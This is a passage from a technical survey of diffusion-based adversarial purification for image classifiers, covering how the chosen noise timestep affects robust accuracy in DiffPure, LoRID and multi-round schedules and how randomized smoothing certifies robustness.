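Changing the attack at a fixed t* = 0.1 moves robust accuracy by 19 points, while the change of timestep moves it by 4. Lee and Kim's better gradients lower it by many more points. A stronger attack may lower accuracy more at some timesteps than at others, so a sweep can only find the best timestep for the attack it uses. In Lee and Kim's own sweep, which the next section covers, accuracy peaks at a later timestep.

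Robust accuracy also depends on the sampler. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one and kept t* at 0.1, standard accuracy rose slightly, to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They did not search again for the best t* with the deterministic sampler, so part of the drop may come from using a value that suits the random version better.

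### Choosing a setting on the pictures used to report it

Researchers normally tune a setting on one set of pictures and report accuracy on another. Nie and colleagues describe no separate set for choosing t*, and their sweep uses the same classifier and AutoAttack budgets as the main tables. The reported accuracies are therefore probably somewhat too high. Suppose five timesteps were equally good, and the difference between any two measured accuracies had the 1.7-point standard error estimated earlier for 512 pictures. The best-scoring timestep would then look about 1.4 points better than it is, on average. That is too small to explain the 5-point lead over adversarial training against ℓ∞, but far larger than the 0.3-point lead against ℓ2.

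Lee and Kim raise a more basic objection. Diffusion models learn without adversarial examples, so, in their view, proper validation of settings such as t* is "impossible in general". The defender has to choose an attack to validate t* against, but purification is attractive largely because the defender need not know the attack. Nie and colleagues describe DiffPure as agnostic to the threat model. This is true of its network weights, but they chose t* separately for ℓ∞ and ℓ2, which a defender could do only by knowing which attack to expect. They also tested one compromise timestep against several kinds of attack, which a later section discusses.

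The 4-point difference under BPDA+EOT suggests that robust accuracy varies too much between t* = 0.075 and 0.125 for a rough guess to be good enough. Zhang and colleagues name heavy dependence on t* as one of the two main drawbacks of diffusion purification, along with the number of network passes it takes.

### Drawing the timestep at random

Since random noise helps protect the classifier, Nie and colleagues also tried making the timestep random. They drew t* uniformly from a range centred on 0.1 for each purification, and tested this defence with ℓ∞ AutoAttack.

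| Range of t* | Range of σ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 exactly | 0.34 | 89.02 ± 0.21 | 70.64 ± 0.39 |
| 0.085 to 0.115 | 0.29 to 0.39 | 88.86 ± 0.22 | 72.14 ± 1.45 |
| 0.075 to 0.125 | 0.26 to 0.43 | 88.04 ± 0.33 | 69.21 ± 2.74 |

The narrow range averaged 1.5 points higher in robust accuracy than the fixed timestep, but this does not show a gain. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the three recommended seeds, the difference has a standard error of √(1.45² + 0.39²)/√3, or about 0.87 points. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in five. The wide range scored 1.4 points lower than the fixed timestep, with an even larger spread, so the test does not show a loss either.

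The attack may also have been weaker against the random timesteps. In this test Nie and colleagues ran only the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, whereas their main results take the lower accuracy of the two versions. The 70.64% for the fixed timestep matches the main result, so the other version would not have lowered it, but it might have lowered the other two figures. They had also chosen the number of noise draws, 20, while t* was fixed, and an attacker may need more draws to average out the extra variation from a random timestep.

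The decline in standard accuracy is better supported. With the wide range, it was about 1 point, more than four times its standard error under the same assumption. A draw is as likely to fall below 0.1 as above it, so the larger timesteps must cause more errors than the smaller ones prevent. This would happen if standard accuracy fell faster as t* grew, as the two-peak example in the previous section suggested it might.

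Nie and colleagues comment that a small amount of variation in the timestep "may improve the robust accuracy in an average sense". They introduced the idea in the preprint as a way to improve performance, but conclude in the conference version that more randomness does not always improve robustness, which fits the numbers better.

### Running time

Nie and colleagues timed the purification of a single picture on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre graphics processor.

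| Dataset and classifier | No purification | t* = 0.05 | t* = 0.1 | t* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.055 s | 5.12 s | 10.56 s | 15.36 s |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.062 s | 5.58 s | 11.13 s | 17.14 s |

Purification time grows in proportion to t*, at about a tenth of a second per step. At t* = 0.1, a CIFAR-10 image takes 190 times as long as it does without purification, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out real-time use. Lowering t* from 0.1 to 0.075 would save about a quarter of the time, so a smaller timestep is better for speed as well as for standard accuracy.

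Testing the defence also takes a lot of computation. A single attack iteration at 100 denoising steps needs 100 network calls. The attacks in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* denoise five steps at a time, which reduces this to about 20.

However, DiffPure's running time grows with t* because its step size is fixed at 0.001. The timestep determines how much noise the purifier has to remove, but the defender can choose how many steps to use. *ADBM* (2024) accordingly ties the computation DiffPure needs to the number of reverse steps. Lee and Kim ran their own sweep with five denoising steps at every timestep. On that schedule, a purifier at t* = 0.2 makes a tenth of the network calls that DiffPure makes at t* = 0.05. But Lee and Kim also found that using more denoising steps can improve robustness.

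## Re-testing under a stronger attack, and several small noisings instead of one

Lee and Kim used better gradients to show that DiffPure was much less robust than Nie and colleagues had measured. They then searched again for the best timestep and found it at t* = 0.2 instead of 0.1. They also found that several light noisings in a row protect a classifier better than one heavier noising. Zollicoffer and colleagues take this idea much further in their defence, LoRID.

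### Why the measured accuracy fell

Lee and Kim blame the weak attack on the adjoint method's numerical solver, so they replaced the method. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in many small steps or in fewer large ones. DiffPure takes 100 steps at t* = 0.1, but a copy that takes 20, which they call a surrogate, is short enough to differentiate directly. This gives the exact gradient of the surrogate, which only resembles the defence.

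| How the attacker gets gradients | Robust accuracy of DiffPure (PGD+EOT, ℓ∞ 8/255) |
|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 74.38 ± 1.03 |
| Surrogate with 20 steps | 46.84 ± 1.44 |
| Surrogate with 10 steps | 50.12 ± 1.18 |
| Surrogate with 4 steps | 62.93 ± 1.02 |

Even the crudest surrogate lowered robust accuracy by 11 points more than the adjoint method did. The adjoint method also gave a weaker attack on a deterministic version of DiffPure, which adds no fresh noise during denoising for the attacker to average over. That version kept 70.47% robust accuracy under the adjoint method and 35.96% when Lee and Kim differentiated through the whole process.

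With surrogate gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, about 17 points higher than under PGD+EOT, and the gap between the two attacks widened as the timestep grew. Against the ℓ2 attack at t* = 0.075, its robust accuracy under PGD+EOT was 79.45%, slightly above the 78.58% that Nie and colleagues had reported. The re-test therefore lowered DiffPure's measured robustness mainly for ℓ∞ attacks, where it went from about 5 points above the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size to almost 20 points below it.

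### The best timestep moves

Lee and Kim then varied the timestep from 30 to 300 steps against PGD+EOT, using five denoising steps for both the defence and the attack. As the timestep increased, standard accuracy fell, while robust accuracy rose until 200 steps and then declined. In a separate comparison of samplers, robust accuracy rose from 44.77% at 100 steps to 50.43% at 200 with DDPM, and from 37.15% to 51.29% with DDIM. The gain for DDPM is about three times the 1.7-point standard error estimated earlier for a difference between two settings on 512 pictures, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

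A weak attack could plausibly make a small timestep look best. If light noise already defeats most of the attack, extra noise mostly damages the picture, and accuracy soon starts to fall. A stronger attack leaves more for extra noise to remove, so accuracy peaks at a larger timestep. The two sweeps also differ in the number of denoising steps, so the attack may not explain the whole shift.

The new peak also depends on the attack used to measure it. Lee and Kim found that giving the attacker a more faithful surrogate usually helped slightly, but at 200 steps it sometimes made the attack less effective. This suggests the attack handles the extra randomness at large timesteps poorly, so some of the robustness measured there may disappear under a better attack.

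*ADBM* reports a later sweep with full gradients. The sweep again used 512 CIFAR-10 images and PGD+EOT with 200 iterations and 20 noise draws. The purifier was DDIM with five denoising steps.

| Steps of 1,000 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (ℓ∞ 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.38 | 42.16 |
| 110 | 91.21 | 43.75 |
| 120 | 91.01 | 44.53 |
| 130 | 89.84 | 47.85 |
| 140 | 89.45 | 48.43 |
| 150 | 87.89 | 49.02 |

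Robust accuracy was still rising at 150 steps, which fits a peak near 200. Going from 100 steps to 150 raises accuracy on attacked pictures by 6.9 points and lowers it on clean ones by 4.5. If all mistakes are equally bad, the larger timestep is better only when about 40% or more of the pictures are attacked, since 4.49/(4.49 + 6.86) = 0.40. That is close to the one-third threshold for the 2022 comparison of 0.075 with 0.1.

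The best timestep also depends on the classifier. Nie and colleagues had reported that combining purification with adversarial training works better than using either alone. When Lee and Kim put a purifier in front of two adversarially trained classifiers, robust accuracy fell as the timestep grew.

| Adversarially trained classifier | No purification | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.32 | 54.02 ± 0.98 | 51.52 ± 1.96 |
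| Gowal and colleagues' | 69.03 | 58.24 ± 0.49 | 52.97 ± 1.38 |

No noise was the best of the three settings for these classifiers. They already resist small perturbations, so the purifier helps them less, and it replaces fine detail that they use.

### Denoising steps and averaged runs

At a fixed timestep, Lee and Kim found that extra denoising steps helped DDPM more than DDIM. *ADBM* gives figures for t* = 100.

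| Sampler and measure | 1 denoising step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, standard accuracy | 17.58 | 68.75 | 84.77 | 90.49 |
| DDPM, robust accuracy | not reported | 31.25 | 41.02 | 45.83 |
| DDIM, standard accuracy | 91.80 | 92.38 | 92.18 | 93.50 |
| DDIM, robust accuracy | 41.41 | 42.16 | 41.02 | 41.21 |

DDIM works about as well in one step as in a hundred, while this DDPM sampler needs many steps. This is probably because DDPM adds fresh noise, and a sampler that takes large steps has few left to remove it. Lee and Kim's DDPM results with few steps are much better than these, perhaps because the two groups scale the fresh noise differently when they skip steps. DDIM looks like the safer choice for a defender who wants speed, though its robust accuracy is around 4 points lower.

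The defender can recover some of the accuracy lost on clean pictures at a large timestep by purifying each picture several times with different noise, classifying each copy and combining the predictions. At t* = 200, Lee and Kim found that combining 40 runs raised standard accuracy by 8.17 points over a single run, while robust accuracy stayed about the same. Many errors on clean pictures at that timestep must therefore come from an unlucky noise draw, which combining the runs corrects. With five denoising steps per run, 40 runs would take 200 network calls, twice as many as DiffPure makes.

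### Eight rounds of noising

A defender can also run the purifier on its own output. With t* fixed at 100 steps, Lee and Kim found that each extra round raised robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy. On ImageNet at 200 steps, a second round raised robust accuracy from 19.84% to 25.00% and lowered standard accuracy from 64.80% to 59.06%.

They then gave each round its own timestep and found experimentally that using small ones first helps. On CIFAR-10, their schedule has four rounds of 30 steps, two of 50 and two of 125. The last two rounds instead have 200 steps each on ImageNet and 80 each on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. Every round uses DDPM with as many denoising steps as noising steps, and the defence combines ten complete runs.

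The one-dimensional Gaussian example from the theory section shows why splitting the noise could help. Each round leaves a fraction of the perturbation, and these fractions multiply across rounds. The noise levels σ for 30, 50 and 125 steps are 0.11, 0.17 and 0.43.

| Data variance along the direction | One noising to 100 steps | One noising to 200 steps | Eight rounds (CIFAR-10 schedule) |
|---|---|---|---|
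| 0.01 | 8% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 16% | 5% |
| 1 | 90% | 66% | 64% |

The eight rounds do about as much damage along the high-variance direction, where the picture's main features lie, as a single noising to 200 steps, but they remove far more of the attack along the other two directions. Making a single noising larger gives diminishing returns, because the share of the perturbation that survives falls only as 1/σ² once the noise is large. Repeated small noisings shrink the perturbation by the same factor each time.

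Small rounds are also less likely to turn a picture into one of another class. In the example with two narrow peaks, a single noising to 200 steps moves 12% of values to the wrong peak, while the eight rounds move about 3%, nearly all of it in the two rounds of 125 steps. Neither example gives a reason to put the small rounds first, because the surviving shares multiply to the same result in any order.

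Lee and Kim tested the schedule with PGD+EOT and surrogate gradients.

| Dataset and attack | Classifier | DiffPure standard | DiffPure robust | Eight rounds standard | Eight rounds robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 90.07 | 46.84 | 90.16 | 55.82 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 90.43 | 51.13 | 90.53 | 56.88 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.41 | 79.45 | 90.16 | 83.59 |
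| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 71.48 | 38.71 | 70.74 | 42.15 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 97.85 | 34.30 | 95.55 | 49.65 |

The schedule beat DiffPure in every row. On ImageNet it also beat the best adversarially trained classifier tested, which had 39.11%, but adversarial training remained ahead on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 reached 66.01% under PGD, 10 points above the eight rounds.

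Part of the 9-point gain on CIFAR-10 probably comes from adding more noise. The squared noise levels of the eight rounds sum to 0.47, which is the σ² of a single noising to about 190 steps, while DiffPure uses 100. A fairer baseline is the 50.43% that DDPM kept at 200 steps in a single round, which reduces the gain to about 5 points. Combining ten runs also helps the schedule's standard accuracy, whereas DiffPure classifies only one purified copy.

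The attack on the schedule was cruder than the attack on DiffPure. One run of the defence makes 470 network calls. Lee and Kim attacked it through six simplified copies and reported the lowest accuracy, 55.82%, which came from a copy with three rounds and seven calls. That copy covers a 125-step round in jumps of 25 steps. In the attack on DiffPure, jumps of that size had left accuracy 16 points higher than jumps of 5 did, but halving the jumps did not strengthen the attack on the schedule (accuracy was 56.13%). The copies imitate the defence's rounds, so Zollicoffer and colleagues go too far when they object that the attackers in this test did not know about the defence. Still, 55.82% is best read as an upper limit on the schedule's accuracy under attack.

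The schedule is also slow. Nie and colleagues measured about a tenth of a second per step, so 470 steps take about 50 seconds per picture, compared with 10.56 seconds for DiffPure at t* = 0.1. Ten runs one after another would take more than eight minutes. The ImageNet schedule needs 620 steps per run.

### LoRID: many very small rounds

LoRID first applies a Tucker decomposition, which approximates the picture's multi-dimensional array of pixel values using a limited number of basic patterns along each dimension. This approximation keeps the picture's strong, regular structure and drops weak detail, including some of the attack. LoRID then runs L rounds of noising and denoising at a very early timestep. Zollicoffer and colleagues typically use 10 to 40 rounds, each reaching only 1% to 10% of the full noising process.

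They write a setting as a pair of numbers, so (20, 24) means 24 rounds of 20 steps. Their pseudocode instead divides the first number among the rounds, but 20 divided by 24 rounds down to zero, so the first number must be the timestep of each round.

Their theoretical case for many rounds compares schedules with the same total number of steps, which makes looping look better than it is. Noise grows roughly with the square of the timestep early in the process, so 24 rounds of 20 steps add far less noise than one noising to step 480. For Gaussian data with variance 1, the error term in their bound is 0.14 for the 24 rounds and 0.90 for the single noising. Comparing schedules that add equal noise is more informative, and the 24 rounds add about as much noise as a single noising to step 111.

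At equal noise, the rounds still remove more of the attack than the single noising in the Gaussian example. Along a direction with data variance 1, both keep 87% of a perturbation. Along a direction with variance 0.1, the rounds keep 25% and the single noising keeps 41%. Any class-relevant detail along that direction also shrinks by the same amount.

Zollicoffer and colleagues chose the timestep and the number of rounds using mainly standard accuracy, which can be measured without an attack, and aimed to keep it acceptable. They warn that the settings with the highest standard accuracy give poor robustness. On CIFAR-10, they tested the defence using AutoAttack with exact gradients, against an attacker who knew both settings.

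| Attack | Classifier | Rounds × steps | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | DiffPure's robust accuracy in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 24 × 20 | 84.20 | 59.14 | 46.88 |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 20 × 25 | 84.60 | 66.40 | 45.31 |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 40 × 10 | 86.90 | 59.20 | 45.31 |
| ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 30 × 15 | 85.4 | 77.9 | 64.06 |
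| ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 24 × 20 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 64.06 |

The paper's first-page summary gives 54.14% for what appears to be the result in the first row. This is probably a misprint for 59.14%, which matches the stated gain of 12.26 points over DiffPure.

Total noise still seems to matter with many rounds. For WideResNet-70-16, 20 rounds of 25 steps add as much noise as noising once for about 122 steps, and 40 rounds of 10 steps add as much as noising once for about 83. The noisier 20-round setting had 7 points higher robust accuracy and 2 points lower standard accuracy, which is the usual trade-off.

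These gains over DiffPure may be overstated. In Lee and Kim's test, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 17 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD+EOT. If the same holds for LoRID, its 59.14% could fall substantially under PGD+EOT. DiffPure's 46.88% comes from *DiffAttack* (2023), which used an attack built against diffusion purifiers, so the two defences apparently faced different attacks. LoRID's standard accuracy is also about 5 points lower than DiffPure's in the first row.

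On ImageNet, 30 rounds of 5 steps gave 73.98% standard and 56.54% robust accuracy under PGD+EOT with surrogate gradients. Zollicoffer and colleagues compare the robust accuracy with 42.15% for the eight-round schedule. But they list their classifier as a WideResNet-28-10, while the 42.15% is for a ResNet-50, so both the defence and the classifier differ across the 14-point gap.

There is much less evidence for the low-rank Tucker step than for the rounds. None of the adaptive results above is labeled as using it, and Zollicoffer and colleagues leave it out on large datasets because it takes a lot of computation. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against attackers who knew only the classifier. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 88.12% with the step and 88.39% without it. At 32/255, it was 78.04% with the step and 69.87% without it. Such attacks barely affect a purified system at the usual budget, so these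 tests show at most that the step helps against very large perturbations from an attacker who doesn't know about the purification.

The LoRID paper reports that its method runs 2.3 times as fast as DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 times as fast on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is surprising, since LoRID's 24 rounds of 20 steps need 480 network calls, while DiffPure needs 100. LoRID's network or sampler must take much less time per call.

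### Later re-tests at the usual timestep

Several groups have since re-tested DiffPure at t* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 against the ℓ∞ attack of 8/255. *DiffAttack* reports that DiffPure's robust accuracy dropped from 70.64% to 46.88%. Liu and colleagues used exact gradients and measured the 55.96% mentioned earlier. They also re-tested GDMP, a purifier that steers the denoiser towards the input, and measured a robust accuracy of 40.97%, compared with the claimed 90.10%.

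The lowest of these DiffPure figures, 45.83%, comes from the full-gradient test in *ADBM*. It appears to apply to the larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16, for which Lee and Kim had found 51.13%. Doubling the noise draws gave 45.64% and doubling the iterations gave 46.16%, so this kind of attack had probably reached its limit. The test queried the diffusion model 400,000 times for each picture. Under a similar attack, the optimisation-based purifier of Zhang and colleagues kept only 13.28%.

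About 46% is therefore a reasonable estimate of DiffPure's robust accuracy at the usual timestep when the attacker has good gradients and the defender purifies each picture once. Liu and Wei's 23.7% applies to an attacker who knows the noise draws.

Classifying only one purified copy of each picture may overstate a defence's robustness. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that an attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly until one noise draw gives the wrong label. A picture that the defence classifies correctly on 90% of draws has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being classified correctly on all ten of ten submissions. A login system can limit this attack by blocking someone after a few attempts, but a spam filter usually cannot.

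Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected several errors in earlier gradient code and counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications failed. Robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. They also found that the specialised attacks in *DiffAttack* and *DiffHammer* did worse than standard attacks with correct gradients.

Repeated submission may also lower the best timestep below the 200 steps found with single purifications. More noise makes the purified picture less predictable, which helps when the attacker gets one attempt but gives a persistent attacker a wider range of outcomes to draw from.

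Kassis and colleagues also argue that an attacker who follows accurate gradients through the purifier mostly exploits the denoising network, not the classifier, by steering the network into producing images that the classifier gets wrong. The attack changes only the network's inputs and outputs, although their theorem describes it as changing the network's weights. Their practical point still holds, because guarantees that assume a perfect denoiser don't cover a trained network on inputs chosen to mislead it.

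As a remedy they propose a majority vote over many purified copies, much like the 40 combined runs in Lee and Kim's experiment. Voting removes most of the benefit of resubmitting a picture, and it restored part of the robustness against ordinary ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. But perturbations that change neighbouring pixels together in smooth patterns brought robustness close to zero even with voting. *TARO* reports the same outcome on CIFAR-10, with 0.0% robustness for both DiffPure with another diffusion model and a one-step denoiser. These perturbations don't follow the usual ℓp budgets, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 46%.

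The Gaussian example suggests why no timestep would remove them. Natural pictures vary most in their smooth, large-scale patterns, so these perturbations probably lie along the high-variance directions, where any noise strong enough to remove them would also erase the picture's content.

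## Setting the timestep from a provable guarantee

Every robust accuracy reported so far is an upper limit. Randomised smoothing, which predates diffusion purifiers, gives a lower limit that holds against any attack whose change to the image stays within a stated ℓ2 norm. It also removes the need to search for t*, because the defender chooses a noise level σ to suit the size of the attack and calculates the timestep from σ.

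### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier out of an existing one. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the picture many times, lets the existing classifier label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose the existing classifier gives that label to a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then no change to the picture with an ℓ2 length below

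R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so it is 0 at p = 0.5, 1.28 at p = 0.9 and 2.33 at p = 0.99.

The proof considers the worst case. Changing the picture by a shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by a. Among all classifiers that give the winning label to a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses most from the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to a. Along that direction the cloud is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the boundary lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from its centre. After the shift, the winning label's share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖a‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖a‖ is below R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Since the classifier could have this flat boundary, proving a larger radius requires knowing more about it than p.

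The proof assumes nothing else about the classifier, which may be a network of any size and may itself be random. The classifier can therefore include a diffusion purifier. The guarantee holds even if the purifier is bad, because a bad purifier only lowers p.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to count how often it occurs, then take a lower confidence limit for p. The chance that the resulting radius is too large is at most 0.1%. The number of copies limits how large the radius can be. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit for p is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. With 10,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 3.20σ.

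### Reading the timestep off the noise level

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so p is low and the radii are small. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate classifier on noisy pictures for each σ. Denoised smoothing, a later approach, puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser, without any retraining.

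Smoothing produces x + σ · noise, so the defender can use the relation that defined σ earlier, this time to find α:

σ² = (1 − α)/α.

The defender fixes σ, solves for α, finds the timestep at which the schedule reaches that α, and multiplies the noisy image by √α before denoising.

The pixel scale needs care. Smoothing papers give σ and R on the attacker's 0 to 1 scale, and this section does the same. The rule needs 2σ, because diffusion models work on the −1 to 1 scale. On the linear schedule, this gives

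t* = [−0.1 + √(0.01 + 39.8 · log(1 + 4σ²))] / 19.9.

| σ (pixels 0 to 1) | σ (pixels −1 to 1) | α | t* | Radius at p = 0.9 | Radius at p = 0.99 | Ceiling with 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.145 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.259 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.397 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.81 |

Putting 0.25 straight into the rule gives t* = 0.073 and only half the intended noise, so every radius calculated from σ = 0.25 is twice as large as it should be. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by working on the −1 to 1 scale and halving the radius at the end.

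The timesteps also depend on the schedule. The diffusion model that Carlini and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 comes from a paper that recommends a schedule in which α follows a squared cosine. On that schedule, with its usual offset of 0.008, the same three noise levels fall at t* of about 0.29, 0.50 and 0.70. σ is therefore safer than t* to carry from one diffusion model to another.

Models with discrete steps rarely have one whose noise level is exactly σ, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes the rule as picking the closest step. This rounding does not weaken the guarantee, because the defender still adds noise of exactly σ and only the step number passed to the denoiser is slightly off.

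The timesteps used for purification are too small for useful certificates. DiffPure's setting for ℓ2 attacks, t* = 0.075, corresponds to σ = 0.128. With 100,000 noisy copies per picture, the largest ℓ2 radius it can certify is 0.49, so it could not certify any picture at the usual budget of 0.5. At t* = 0.1, a picture would need the right label on 99.8% of its noisy copies to be certified at that budget.

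### What more noise buys

Raising σ raises the ceiling in proportion, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, so p falls. Doubling σ increases the radius for a particular picture only if Φ⁻¹(p) falls by less than half. For example, a picture with p = 0.99 at σ = 0.25 has a radius of 0.58, and at σ = 0.5 its radius shrinks if p is below about 0.88.

If the boundary between two classes is flat, p equals Φ(distance/σ), so R equals the picture's true distance from the boundary at every σ. The choice of σ matters because real boundaries are not flat, so heavy noise can reach other classes in many directions. It also matters because the ceiling cuts off large radii when σ is small.

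Carlini and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the vote labels correctly with at least the stated radius. These are their ImageNet results with 10,000 copies per picture.

| σ | t* on the linear schedule | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.145 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.259 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
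| 1.0 | 0.397 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros appear where the radius exceeds the largest one that 10,000 copies can certify, which is 0.80, 1.60 and 3.20 at the three noise levels. The 13.1% at radius 3 confirms that σ is on the 0 to 1 scale, since the largest certifiable radius would otherwise be 1.60.

For each radius up to 2, the best of the three settings is the smallest σ whose ceiling is above that radius. At radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the best σ is between a third and a half of the radius, so a picture is certified only if at least 97.7% of its noisy copies get the right label. CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern. At radius 0.5, σ = 0.25 certifies 63.0% of pictures and σ = 0.5 certifies 53.4%. The three values are coarsely spaced, each double the one before. Carlini and colleagues used them to match earlier work, although a diffusion model can denoise any σ without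 further training.

The 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 14 percentage points above the best earlier result. At radius 3, the method did worse than classifiers trained to handle noise, one of which reached 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that purification error is the cause, since diffusion models tend to "hallucinate" at high noise levels.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a defence's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The two bracket the true value only when they are measured on the same defence. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues certified 55.7% accuracy with WideResNet-28-10, while DiffPure had 79.45% accuracy under PGD+EOT with the same type of classifier. Part of that gap arises because the certified defence adds about twice as much noise. Its standard accuracy was 83.8%, against 91.41% for DiffPure. Certified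 radii are also usually conservative, which adds to the gap.

### One denoising step or many

DiffPure denoises in 100 small steps, whereas Carlini and colleagues run the network once to estimate the clean picture. They found that classifiers were more accurate on these blurry estimates than on the sharper pictures from the full random reverse process. Each random step adds noise, which destroys some information about the original.

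The analysis in *DiffSmooth* (2023) supports the same conclusion, showing that one-shot denoising approximates the mean of the images that the full process would generate. As the theory section noted, a perfect sampler's mean squared error is twice that of this mean.

A deterministic multi-step sampler was more accurate than one-shot denoising, especially at high noise. With WideResNet-28-10, it raised accuracy on unattacked noisy images from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1.0 and from 81.3% to 85.0% at σ = 0.25, but it needs 35 network calls per copy. Liu and colleagues and Nie and colleagues both found that deterministic samplers make a purifier much less robust to attack. That is not a problem here, because the proof relies only on the noise added at the start.

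Carlini and colleagues also trained denoisers on restricted ranges of noise. One trained only at σ = 0.25 gave 79.0% accuracy at that level but 16.2% at σ = 0.5. A standard diffusion model, trained on the full range, gave 85.5% and 72.3% at the same two levels. Passing the wrong timestep to the denoiser could plausibly cause a similar loss, although the certificate would remain valid.

Certification is slow even with one denoising step per copy. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser and classifier together process 825 copies a second on an A100 GPU, so 100,000 copies take two minutes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certification still usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 passes per input. A defender who only needs a label can use far fewer. Cohen and colleagues got an ImageNet label from 100 copies in 0.15 seconds, but their procedure returned no label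 for 12% of images because the vote was too close.

### Why each picture cannot simply have its own σ

The best σ differs from picture to picture, but trying several values on each picture and keeping the one with the largest radius makes the certificate invalid.

Cohen and colleagues' proof compares the noise around x with the same noise around x + a. If the defender chooses σ from the input, an attacker who changes the input may also change σ, in which case x and x + a are passed to different classifiers. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) describes this as a soundness pitfall in existing input-dependent methods.

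Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how much σ may vary between images. When σ differs between two images, the worst-case classifier's boundary is a sphere instead of a plane, and in high dimensions a small difference is enough to defeat the guarantee. For CIFAR-10 with p = 0.999, if σ at the second image is below 95.3% of σ at the first, the proof certifies nothing, however close the two images are. For ImageNet the threshold is 99.4%. With a constant σ of 0.5, the same p gives a radius of 1.55.

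Gaussian noise in many dimensions has an almost fixed length. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. Reducing σ by 5% shortens the noise by 1.4, or about four standard deviations, so the sets of noisy copies of an image at the two noise levels hardly overlap. A classifier could label the first set "cat" and the second "dog", and measurements on the first set would not reveal this.

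Súkeník and colleagues concluded that several earlier papers that optimised σ separately for each test picture had reported certificates without a valid proof. Their repair sets σ according to how far the picture lies from its 20 nearest training pictures, and lets σ change by at most 1% or 2% per unit of ℓ2 distance. On CIFAR-10 this helped when the typical σ was 0.12 or 0.25 and generally hurt at 0.5. It did not significantly change standard accuracy and was too numerically unstable to use on ImageNet.

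### Certificates that let the noise vary

The proof fails when σ changes between a picture and its neighbours. If σ is constant across the whole certified ball, the adaptive classifier is the same function as a fixed-σ classifier there, and the original theorem applies. Outside the ball, σ may take any value. The difficulty is proving that σ stays constant near the picture. One early approach stored a region around each test picture with its own σ, but this made the classifier's answers depend on which pictures came earlier.

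Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, avoid the stored regions by using a cascade of fixed-σ votes. The cascade starts with the largest σ and returns any label with a clear majority. Otherwise it moves to the next smaller σ, and it abstains if every vote is too close. One diffusion model serves all the noise levels, since only t* changes.

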